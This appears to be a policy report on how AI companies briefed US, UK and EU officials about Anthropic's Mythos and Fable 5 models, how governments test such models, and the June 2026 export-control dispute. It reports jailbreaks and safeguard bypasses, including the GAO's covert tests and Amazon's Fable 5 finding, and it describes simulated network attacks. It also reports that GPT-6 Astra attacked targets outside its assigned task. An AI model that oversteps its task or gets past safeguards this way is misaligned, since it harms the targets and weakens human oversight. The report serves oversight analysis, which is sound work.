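Carlini presented his findings to other security researchers before the government's alarm became public. About 700 of them attended his March demonstration in San Francisco, where he showed a critical bug in Ghost, a web-publishing program, and the one in Linux. He said current models were "better vulnerability researchers than I am", the Hindustan Times reported. His audience could check the work for mistakes, which few officials could have done.

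Anthropic's policy leadership met legislators in the same month. On 18 March Clark, who had recently become the company's head of public benefit, met privately with members of both parties on the House Homeland Security Committee. According to *Anthropic's Clark Briefs Lawmakers Amid Suit* (Thomas, 2026), they discussed how others can copy advanced AI systems and how sensitive technology crosses borders. They spent little time on Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a "supply chain risk".

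Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call with several chief executives and questioned them about the security of AI models and how to respond to cyberattacks. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), which relied on a CNBC report, places the call a week before the release and lists Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft and two cybersecurity companies as participants. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* gives a slightly different account, dating the call to April and including Elon Musk.

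Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The same day, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to warn them about the risks from Mythos and similar models. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) attributed its account to people familiar with the matter. The officials were now giving a briefing themselves, passing on the company's claims to people who would have to act on them.

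On 17 April Amodei went to the White House to meet Susie Wiles, the chief of staff. Bessent joined them, according to sources cited in Axios's *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026). Clubic's *Le PDG d'Anthropic se rend à la Maison-Blanche*, citing Politico, also listed Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Trump adviser cited by Clubic said one aim was to separate truth from exaggeration about what Mythos could do. None of these accounts mentions a researcher attending. A White House official said the government would need a technical evaluation period before it used any new technology, so the White House apparently did not expect the meeting to settle what Mythos could do.

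Both sides had other business too. Anthropic was negotiating early access to Mythos for government agencies while fighting the Pentagon in court. It had also hired Brian Ballard, a lobbyist who raised more than $50 million for Trump's 2024 campaign, according to Ramkumar and Hagey in *Anthropic-CEO trifft US-Regierungsvertreter*. Wiles had worked at Ballard's firm for years, Clubic reported. The White House called the meeting "productive and constructive", which could refer to talks about the model, the lawsuit or both.

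OpenAI held its own demonstration in Washington on 21 April, for about 50 people who work on cyber defence across the federal government. Axios named two speakers, Chris Lehane and OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker. Lehane said the company's approach would give more organisations, such as local water utilities, access to advanced tools, and Baker talked about sharing threat intelligence. Most of the audience handled day-to-day cyber tasks, so they could probably have made use of more technical detail than a typical group of legislators could.

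Two days later, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed staff of the House Homeland Security Committee in separate classified sessions. *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (Axios, 2026) cites a committee aide as saying that the sessions covered the new models, the security of critical infrastructure and alleged Chinese copying of American AI. Axios did not name the speakers, so it is unclear whether the staff could question anyone who had run the tests. The separate sessions gave the staff a chance to compare the two companies' answers.

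Members of the committee saw Mythos firsthand on 13 May. Logan Graham of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and Josh Tilstra of its national security policy team led the briefing, according to CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos*, which credited The Hill for the names. This is the clearest public example from that spring of a delegation that combined technical and policy staff. But several important members were absent, including Bennie Thompson, the committee's top Democrat, and both leaders of its cybersecurity subcommittee. Delia Ramirez, one of the subcommittee leaders, was due to get a summary from staff, so she would have missed any caveat they left out.

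### What changed officials' minds

A year earlier, senior members of the administration had openly scorned AI safety. In February 2025 Vance said "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote of a "doomer industrial complex". By spring 2026 the White House was considering a formal review of new models before release and opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributed the change to Mythos. Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

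The timing suggests that the private briefings influenced Bessent and Vance. Bessent was warning bankers on the day Anthropic announced the model, too early to have been prompted by coverage of the launch. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) described him as "early to sound the alarm". TheWrap reported that Vance became more concerned after a White House briefing on Mythos. These accounts rest mostly on unnamed sources, and some officials may want credit for noticing the danger first.

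Sacks is a weaker example. He accused Anthropic of "scare tactics" over Mythos, but in April he also said on a podcast that its warning about cyberattacks was "more on the real side". It is not clear which remark came first, and someone can distrust a company in general and still believe one of its claims. Newsmax reported his reason, which was that models that get better at coding will also get better at finding bugs and combining them into exploits. Anyone following the field could have concluded that without a briefing. He had also recently left his job as AI adviser, so his remarks are poor evidence of what persuaded the people still in office.

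Officials had other sources of information. The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos and called it a "step up" from earlier systems. The National Security Agency (NSA) used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft products, which probably taught it more than any presentation could. Public hostility to data centres was also making the administration's enthusiasm for AI harder to defend. Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026) reports that unnamed officials later traced days of alarm to the preview and staged rollout of Mythos, but this does not separate the effect of the briefings from that of the model's existence.

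The briefings probably do more to explain why a few officials acted so early than why policy then changed. Not everyone who was alarmed came to support strict rules. Bessent defended the June executive order's voluntary approach, telling Senator Mark Warner that it struck "a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

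### Live demonstrations

In the same week as the classified staff briefings, members of the House committee attended a separate session on jailbroken models. They saw how someone could use such a model to help carry out a school shooting or a bombing. Representative August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, told reporters that what he had seen "with just a short amount of time typing in questions, is very scary". His colleague Andy Ogles was struck that most of it was "readily off the shelf and easy to access". Axios reported that the session made members feel a new urgency to regulate AI.

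This worked because the harms were familiar, the method was ordinary typing, and nobody needed to understand software to follow it. But legislators who watch a model answer a dangerous question can't tell from that whether the answer is accurate or whether a search engine would have given the same help. Pfluger concluded that models need guardrails, but the models in the session already had guardrails, which someone had defeated. It would have been more useful to ask the presenters how much effort that took and which models it failed on.

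Anthropic's demonstrations were more technical but had a similar effect. The committee's chair, Andrew Garbarino, described one in which the company told Mythos to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money. Mythos did so, he said, and then found and repaired the same flaw. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," he told Punchbowl News, according to The News International's *It's scary* (2026). An official watching this should ask whether the target was a copy of a real bank's system or one Anthropic had built for the demonstration, and whether it had the defences a bank would have.

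A presenter can also choose which run to show. If a model succeeds in only 5% of attempts and the company makes 20, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The company could show officials a recording of a success without faking anything, and they could easily think the model works nearly every time. A live run is harder to cherry-pick, but the presenter may have practised on a task where the model is reliable.

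The best remedy is to show more than one run. Officials could choose a target from a set the company has not rehearsed, and the presenter could give the success rate beforehand and run the same task on an older model. A failed attempt would also show officials roughly where the capability ends.

Demonstrations may also lead the audience to conclusions the evidence does not support. After the May session, a committee aide said it had reinforced the urgency of getting the most advanced US models to federal agencies, according to GovExec's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool* (2026). This may be good policy, but a company selling such models would also want it. Another attendee told CyberScoop that members were focused on keeping the US lead in computing power. A demonstration of software flaws could have given them little information about that.

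### ControlAI's briefings in the UK

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* gives a more detailed account of persuading legislators, from outside the AI companies. Leticia García Martínez wrote it about her work as policy adviser at ControlAI, a civil society group that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. Between late 2024 and May 2025, she briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians, including members of the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. She reports that about one in three publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk.

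She treats public support as a better measure of a meeting's success than compliments, because politicians are usually too polite to say that a meeting wasted their time. Around 80 to 85% of the politicians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, and few had staff with time to study it. She advises against simply asserting that AI could cause human extinction. She showed them a 2023 statement to that effect and its list of signatories, who included Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies.

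The campaign reported its own results and had no control group. Parliamentarians who accept a meeting about AI risk may already be more worried than their colleagues, and García Martínez at first looked for people with an interest in AI. To measure the effect, ControlAI could have chosen at random which willing members to brief first, then compared their support with that of members still waiting. One in three of the members briefed went on to sign, but the share who signed because of the briefing could be much smaller.

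The group was also asking for a different kind of judgment. A parliamentarian can decide that extinction is worth worrying about because respected scientists do, but a list of famous names is little help in answering the narrower question of whether a particular model can break into a bank.

### The charge of scare tactics

Some of the parliamentarians García Martínez met suspected technology executives of exaggerating the risks to attract investment. In the United States, some industry experts similarly wondered whether Anthropic's claims about Mythos were a marketing ploy. The suspicion is reasonable, because saying that a model surpasses human experts at hacking advertises it as well as warning about it, and OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 had seemed excessive even to Carlini.

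One reply is that Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos from the public. That is some evidence of sincerity, but it is hard to know how much revenue the company lost. Anthropic still offered the model to around 40 organisations, and the White House worried that the company lacked the computing power to serve government customers too, which Anthropic denied. If it could not have served many more customers, it lost less by turning them away.

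García Martínez replies differently, pointing to people who had no financial reason to warn anyone, such as the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak about the risks, and to employees who were willing to lose valuable shares. They are good evidence that the general worry is sincere, but their sincerity cannot establish what a particular model can do.

Clark's remarks count slightly against the charge. According to Fortune (2026), he said Mythos was not a "special model", which someone trying to sell it would not usually say. But a company that wants government to prepare for a whole class of models might well say it, so this evidence is also weak.

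A developer's commercial motive gives officials a reason to check its warning but doesn't show whether the warning is true, so the best reply to suspicion about that motive is evidence from outside the company. The UK institute's tests supported the claim that Mythos was a real advance, but the institute said it could exploit systems with "weak security posture", a narrower claim than that it threatened the whole economy. Officials can accept that a model is dangerous without accepting everything its developer says about the consequences.

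### How a finding changed in the retelling

Even an accurate briefing can mislead people who hear about it second-hand. By mid-May General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, had briefed Senator Warner on Mythos. On 11 June Warner told an open hearing of the Senate Banking Committee that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He was arguing for mandatory testing before release and named Rudd as his source.

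Less than two weeks later, an anonymous US official gave AP a more limited account. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos together, and it had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026) also stressed the difference between finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them.

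"Identified vulnerabilities in" and "broke into" describe different stages of an attack. Someone who finds a vulnerability has not yet entered the system, and may be detected or blocked by other defenses after entering. Warner's version also covered almost all classified systems, which the official did not confirm.

The source of the difference is unclear. Rudd may have put it strongly, Warner may have shortened what he heard, or the official may have played down the result. The NSA declined to comment. The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists four witnesses for the hearing, from a trade association and three research or policy groups. None came from the NSA or Anthropic, so no witness could be expected to correct the claim from first-hand knowledge.

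The claim changed again as it spread. The Economist quoted Warner accurately, but some social media users then reported that the NSA had confirmed a breach, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI*. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions", and that it had been a mistake not to add caveats.

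A briefing could have put the finding like this:

In an authorised test with US intelligence agencies, Mythos identified vulnerabilities in some highly sensitive government systems within hours. The test does not show that Mythos could exploit them in that time. Nobody outside the test broke into these systems.

This version uses only what the official told AP and what Straight Arrow reported. Rudd could presumably have given Warner more in private, including how many systems the testers examined, what access they started with, how many flaws they exploited and how long human testers would have needed. If the model broke into some systems, the briefing should have counted them separately from those in which it only found flaws.

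García Martínez advises keeping a pitch simple because legislators have to repeat it in their own words. In a capability briefing, the caveat has to be as short and memorable as the claim so that legislators repeat both. Warner could easily have said at the hearing, "It found the flaws in hours, but we don't know that it could use them." The company or agency can leave that sentence with officials in writing, next to the longer account of the test.

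## Having government specialists test the company's claims

When government specialists test a model themselves, officials no longer have to rely on the company's claims about what the model can do. The specialists can measure how often an attack works, try the same task on a weaker model and look for gaps in the safeguards. But they need the company to supply the model and usually to help them run it, so company staff can influence the result without handling the data.

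### How a test proceeds

In the United States, a test starts with an agreement because no federal law requires a developer to hand over an unreleased model. The law firm WilmerHale's client note, *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), tells developers to expect careful negotiation over which materials they provide, how long testing lasts, who receives the information, and how the government handles trade secrets and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

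Company lawyers and policy staff can shape the test when they negotiate the agreement, before any engineer is involved. If the agreement covers only cyberattacks, the specialists won't test whether the model helps with biological weapons. The company may also ask to review the findings before anyone publishes them. It has a good reason to remove a working exploit or a trade secret, but a broader right of review would let it argue about wording until after the launch. Officials can avoid this by limiting the review to factual errors and listed kinds of sensitive material, and by setting a deadline.

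The company then gives the evaluators access, ideally to one version of the model with its safeguards and one without. Company engineers set up the access and explain how the safeguards work together. They can also share the score a filter gave each request for how suspicious it was, because an evaluator who sees only refusals can't tell whether each new attempt is closer to getting past the filter.

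The company can influence the result mainly through the access it gives evaluators. It decides when they get the model, and if they get it only a few days before launch, they will have time for only a few tests and the company will have little time to fix what they find. It also decides which version they get. Developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and a later one can be considerably more capable. Officials should ask whether the evaluators tested the version the company will release.

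Next, the evaluators run their own tests. These should be new to the developer, who might otherwise train the model on them, deliberately or by accident. In July 2026 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, started a programme that tests models on data it keeps hidden for this reason, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Evaluators also choose the tools a model can use and how much text it may process on each task, and setting that limit too low can make a dangerous model look harmless.

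Evaluators and company engineers talk while the tests run, in Anthropic's case daily at critical points. The engineers can often tell whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because part of the test was broken. But they have more reason to question a result that would delay a launch than one that would help it. If evaluators fix only the faults the company points out, the final result will favor the company even if every correction is right. Evaluators can guard against this by writing down their plan before testing, recording each change and who suggested it, and looking just as hard for faults in results the company likes.

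After testing, the evaluators may write a detailed list of flaws for the company, a classified assessment for officials with clearance and a summary for the public. Sometimes the public learns the findings only from the company. CAISI's favourable view of Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, for example, reached the public through Anthropic. Executives can also speak to a minister or a White House adviser before the evaluators' report arrives, who may then read the findings with the company's explanation already in mind.

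### The US agreements and the June order

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On 5 May 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards.

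Specialists from other agencies can join these evaluations and comment on them through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes on AI and national security. A company's technical staff can thus reach several agencies through one test. NIST's announcement did not list the 40 evaluations, their results or the terms of the agreements, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations found a serious problem or whether a developer may ask for changes to a report.

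President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which directed several agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive it early, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

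Developers have considerable leeway under these terms. Thirty days is a maximum, so a company could offer three. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that an unsigned draft of the order had set the period at 90 days. The period comes before the release to trusted partners, which may happen well before a public release or without one, as with Mythos Preview. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so being unusually good at biology would not make a model a covered model.

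The order also rules out mandatory licences or permits for releasing a model. WilmerHale read this as leaving developers in control of release dates, with no government veto. NIST had already said in May that its agreements supported testing in classified environments, although the firm thought classified evaluation by national security agencies was new. The bigger change is probably that the NSA, which has its own uses for models that can break into computers, now decides which ones deserve attention.

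Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), doubted that the scheme would stay voluntary in practice. It warned that the government might use early access to win concessions from developers. It also warned that, because the thresholds are classified, officials could widen or narrow the review without telling the public. Both risks are plausible. A developer that wants federal contracts or fears export controls may not feel free to refuse a request.

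There is little public evidence of how the government has applied the order. The White House finished the framework on 3 August but did not disclose the measures it would use or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It invited companies to review the framework, so developers could see terms that the public could not (SiliconANGLE, 2026, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*). By early December, neither the government nor any developer appeared to have named a model that had gone through the framework.

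The government influenced releases anyway, as OpenAI's changes to GPT-5.6 showed. The deadlines officials set on 3 December were part of the separate White House accord, under which the companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters. An auditor hired by the company is no substitute for a government test, because the company can choose a different auditor next year.

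### Anthropic's promises of 30 June

On 30 June 2026, the day the government lifted export controls on two of Anthropic's models, the company went further than the order. It promised to give designated government partners early access to new models and their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work beside government evaluators during the tests. It also promised to form teams to work on the government's priorities and to provide "a significant compute allocation" (computing power) for government testing and research.

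Anthropic also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to share the safeguards it built in response so that officials could test them independently. It would show the government its reports on hostile users before publishing them. This information would help evaluators after a release, when thousands of outsiders are looking for weaknesses that a small team missed.

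Anthropic did not say how many engineers it would assign, how much computing power it would provide or how many days evaluators would have. It promised early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, but did not say who would decide which models qualify. It promised testing before "broad release", which could still allow a limited release to selected customers first. The company made all these promises just after the government had forced two of its products off the market, so it had strong reasons to be generous whatever the law required.

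Company engineers who help the evaluators will also see how the government tests models. Even an engineer with no wish to cheat may then work on the next model knowing which tasks will be used to test it. Evaluators can keep part of their test set from company staff and compare the results on both parts. If a later model does much better on the tasks that the engineers saw, the evaluators should suspect that it was trained to do well on those tasks.

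### The British tests of Mythos Preview

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more about its methods than CAISI did about its 40 evaluations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two ways AISI tested the model in April 2026. One was a set of "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

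The other was a simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones. It has 32 steps, from first looking around the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimated that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all its attempts, against 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Since the three complete attempts account for 96 of roughly 220 steps, the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

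The test conditions favoured the attacker. The testers told Mythos to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, it lacked common defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once given access, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might have done better.

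The institute also tested Mythos on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which represents industrial equipment. Mythos failed to complete it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial ones. The result was therefore little evidence of whether Mythos could attack a power station or a factory, and an official who saw only that it had failed a test on industrial systems would have been falsely reassured.

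Anthropic later gave the AI Security Institute a newer checkpoint of the same model. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this checkpoint had completed both networks. It also reported a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The table adds a 95% confidence interval to each result, a range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well.

| Model | Simulated network | Complete attacks | 95% interval |
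|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

### What ten attempts can support

The intervals are wide because each is based on only ten attempts. For 3 successes in 10, the lower end is about 7%, the success rate at which a model would succeed three or more times only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is about 65%, the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times only 2.5% of the time. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the success rate stays the same.

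The rise from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence by itself that the newer version was better. If the two versions were equally good, and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples). The newer version probably was better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not, but these results don't justify telling a minister that the model became twice as capable in a month.

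A more precise comparison would need many more attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, the evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each version. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is up to 4 billion tokens per version. Whoever pays for the computing has some control over how certain the answer can be, and under Anthropic's June promises, the company under test would provide part of that computing.

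More attempts on The Last Ones would not settle whether the model could attack other networks. Ten thousand attempts would give a very accurate success rate for that network, but a bank's network could still be much harder to attack or, if badly run, easier.

When a briefer says that a model "can complete" a network attack, an official should take this to mean that it has done so at least once, in a particular simulation, with a certain amount of help and computing power. Reliability matters less when an attacker can fail without consequences, but on a network with alert defenders, the first failure might prevent any further attempts.

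A claim that a model "cannot complete" a task deserves at least as much suspicion. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts would still fail ten times in a row about 3% of the time. The larger danger is that the claim goes out of date. Officials who learned in April that Mythos could not complete Cooling Tower had outdated information about a month later, when a newer version completed it.

By May, the models had become too good for the institute's shorter tasks, which it uses to estimate how long a job a model can do reliably, measured by the time a human expert would take. Only six of these tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos completed all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates were so high that the institute could not calculate an estimate. Evaluators need a steady supply of harder tests, and the institute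 was building networks with active defenders to provide them.

### Powers to demand access in the EU

The AI Act gives the EU's AI Office powers over providers of general-purpose models that don't depend on the provider's invitation. The Office has been able to use them since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a provider to hand over the technical documents that the Act obliges it to keep, and any other information needed to judge whether it is complying. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and set a deadline, and it can fine a provider for a misleading answer.

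Before sending a request, the office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider. This is the part most like an American technical briefing, and engineers can help explain which records exist and what they would show. A formal answer must come from someone authorised to represent the company or from its lawyers, so the person who knows the test best may draft it for someone else to submit. The company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or wrong.

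Article 92 allows the office to evaluate a model itself, after consulting the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can do this in two situations:

- The information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough to judge whether the provider is complying.
- It wants to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models, especially after a warning from its panel of independent scientists.

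The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It can demand access through the company's API or by other technical means, including access to source code. A structured dialogue about the company's internal tests and safeguards may come first here too. These powers remove some of the company's control over the timing and level of access, but they don't give the office a veto before release.

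So far the office seems to have relied on questions, starting with its requests to more than 30 providers. By early December 2026 it did not appear to have announced an evaluation under Article 92. Missing information is one of the article's grounds for an evaluation, so it makes sense to ask first. But until the office has tested a model against a provider's wishes, nobody will know how well the evaluation power works or whether staff can use the access they obtain.

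### Knowledge and dependence

The case for close technical work is that it lets evaluators learn things they could not learn otherwise. Nobody outside Anthropic could have tested an unreleased version of Mythos without the company's consent. Evaluators who can switch off the safeguards and ask the people who built them how they work can also tell whether a model lacks the knowledge to answer or its filters are blocking the answer.

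Government evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's safeguards without its help. In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They randomly assigned two of the products to a plot involving an explosive device and two to an attack on the electrical grid. They got past the safeguards on each and obtained usable information for planning an attack in less than 12 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*.

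The companies could not choose the version, the date or the questions, so the GAO's result is hard to dismiss as staged. But the investigators made too few attempts to reach statistical significance or compare the four products, as Anthropic pointed out and the GAO accepted. They also drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, so OpenAI had reason to ask which details had come from ChatGPT. Covert testing is a good way to check whether safeguards work for ordinary users, but because it is limited to products already on sale, it comes too late to inform a decision about release.

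The argument against working closely with a company is that evaluators may come to need its goodwill. If they depend on it for the next model, computing power and the engineers who make the test run, they have a reason to avoid upsetting it. CAISI is especially exposed because its budget is small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story reprinted by Head Topics, reports that CAISI has also stopped publishing its research and lacks a permanent leader. Without published results, outsiders cannot check whether dependence has softened its findings.

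According to the same story, companies can limit the access of the private firms they invite to examine their models, or stop hiring those firms. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, questioned what role government testing would have if the largest developers also set up their own evaluations and hired outside firms. One role for a government body is to publish results that the company would have preferred to keep private.

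In September 2026, UK AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber filters switched off, had sometimes attacked targets outside its assigned task in a simulation without being asked to, according to The Next Web. This is better evidence of independence than the Mythos evaluation, which largely supported Anthropic's claims about its model. The institute needed OpenAI's cooperation to run the test and published an embarrassing finding anyway. But OpenAI had already begun releasing Astra by then, so the public could not have used the finding to argue for a delay.

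This case suggests that an evaluator's dependence on a company has more to do with who controls the test than with how often the two sides talk. An evaluator loses very little independence by accepting a company engineer's help with a broken test, but much more if the company also pays for the computing, picks the version to test and approves the report. One case cannot show that close work is harmless, though, particularly since the institute is much better funded than CAISI.

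In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, calls for important claims about AI to rest on verifiable evidence instead of faith in institutions. That standard should apply to government evaluators as well as to companies. UK AISI's posts on Mythos give the number of attempts, the token limits and the weaknesses of the simulated networks. They leave out how many days the institute had with the model, who paid for the computing and whether Anthropic saw a draft. An evaluator could add all three in a few lines without revealing anything that would help an attacker.

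## Handling a dispute, as in the Fable 5 export controls of June 2026

Before Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, US and British government specialists helped look for weaknesses in its safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The two sides spent the next 18 days arguing about how serious one jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had taken it seriously enough. Anthropic's statements and the Commerce Secretary's letters are on record, but nearly everything known about the calls and meetings comes from unnamed people on either side.

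### The access list

Officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. In the spring, the company was widening access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It gave the administration a list of 111 organisations, which officials approved. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access, according to two White House officials cited in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post story reprinted in The Spokesman-Review.

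The officials said Anthropic took days to identify the extra recipients, one of which was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic revoked that company's access. A person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the company's name and said it had shared the name with national security partners. Both accounts could be true if a security agency had the name while the White House was still waiting for it.

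The two sides also disagree about when the government first threatened export controls. The White House said the threat came during the argument over the telecommunications company, a couple of weeks before the shutdown, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). The person close to Anthropic said it came on 12 June. If the White House is right, Anthropic had good reason to treat the next complaint as urgent.

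Officials at the Defense Department, the CIA and the NSA had wanted to impose controls over the access list, but others in the administration urged caution. So when Amazon reported a problem with Fable 5, officials at several agencies already had controls in mind as a remedy.

### From release to shutdown

Officials accused Anthropic of failing to honour the executive order of 2 June on early government access. But agencies had not yet designed the scheme by 9 June, so Anthropic had nothing to join. According to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic later made the stronger claim that it had explicit approval. The government does not appear to have published a reply that would show which account is right.

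Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way to make the model do security work that its safeguards should have blocked, and they promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. The officials encouraged him to call Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

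Politico reported instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback, according to a summary in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*. Axios reported that at least five other companies, which it did not name, also called senior officials.

On Friday 12 June, Bessent, national cyber director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do, then tried to reach Dario Amodei. Officials told Politico they first heard he was at a wellness retreat, which Anthropic called "absolutely false". A person close to the company said officials first tried to reach him around noon and he joined about an hour and a quarter later. According to that person, Anthropic offered officials other senior executives while they waited, but it is unclear whether any of those executives could have agreed to withdraw the model.

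Amodei took part in three calls. He argued that the administration had misunderstood the finding, which was much narrower than a jailbreak that removes all of a model's restrictions. But an unnamed White House official told Politico that the NSA had reviewed Amazon's evidence and believed it showed a serious vulnerability.

The two sides give different accounts of the government's demand and Anthropic's response. A senior official said the administration had been "begging them for hours to work with us". Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and did not explain the threat. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, while a source close to the company said it had never refused to resolve the issue.

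These accounts may describe the same conversation. If officials wanted the model taken down and Amodei explained why the finding was minor, he may have thought he was helping to resolve the problem while they heard a refusal. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official believed the company's reaction had led to the controls.

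A 90-minute deadline that began at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials may have spent the gap trying to persuade the company, or they may have needed it to get President Trump's approval and write the letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order barred foreign nationals from using either model without government approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for all users by about 10 p.m. A US official told Axios that Amodei called Lutnick after realising the order would have this effect, and that Lutnick said this was the goal.

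### Who took part in the talks

Executives handled the first day, and Anthropic's specialists soon joined by video. Officials had asked on Friday morning for technical experts to come to Washington. The experts arrived on Sunday night, which some officials took as a sign that the company did not see an emergency. Anthropic's spokesperson said senior technical staff had met officials by video throughout the weekend. Those meetings were probably enough to explain a test, but the company could have avoided some of the suspicion by sending one expert to Washington on Friday.

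The Commerce Department planned to meet three of the specialists, Logan Graham, Nicholas Carlini and Dave Orr, on 15 June. Willison (2026) identified Orr as Anthropic's head of safeguards. At the meeting, officials could question people who knew both the capability and the safeguards.

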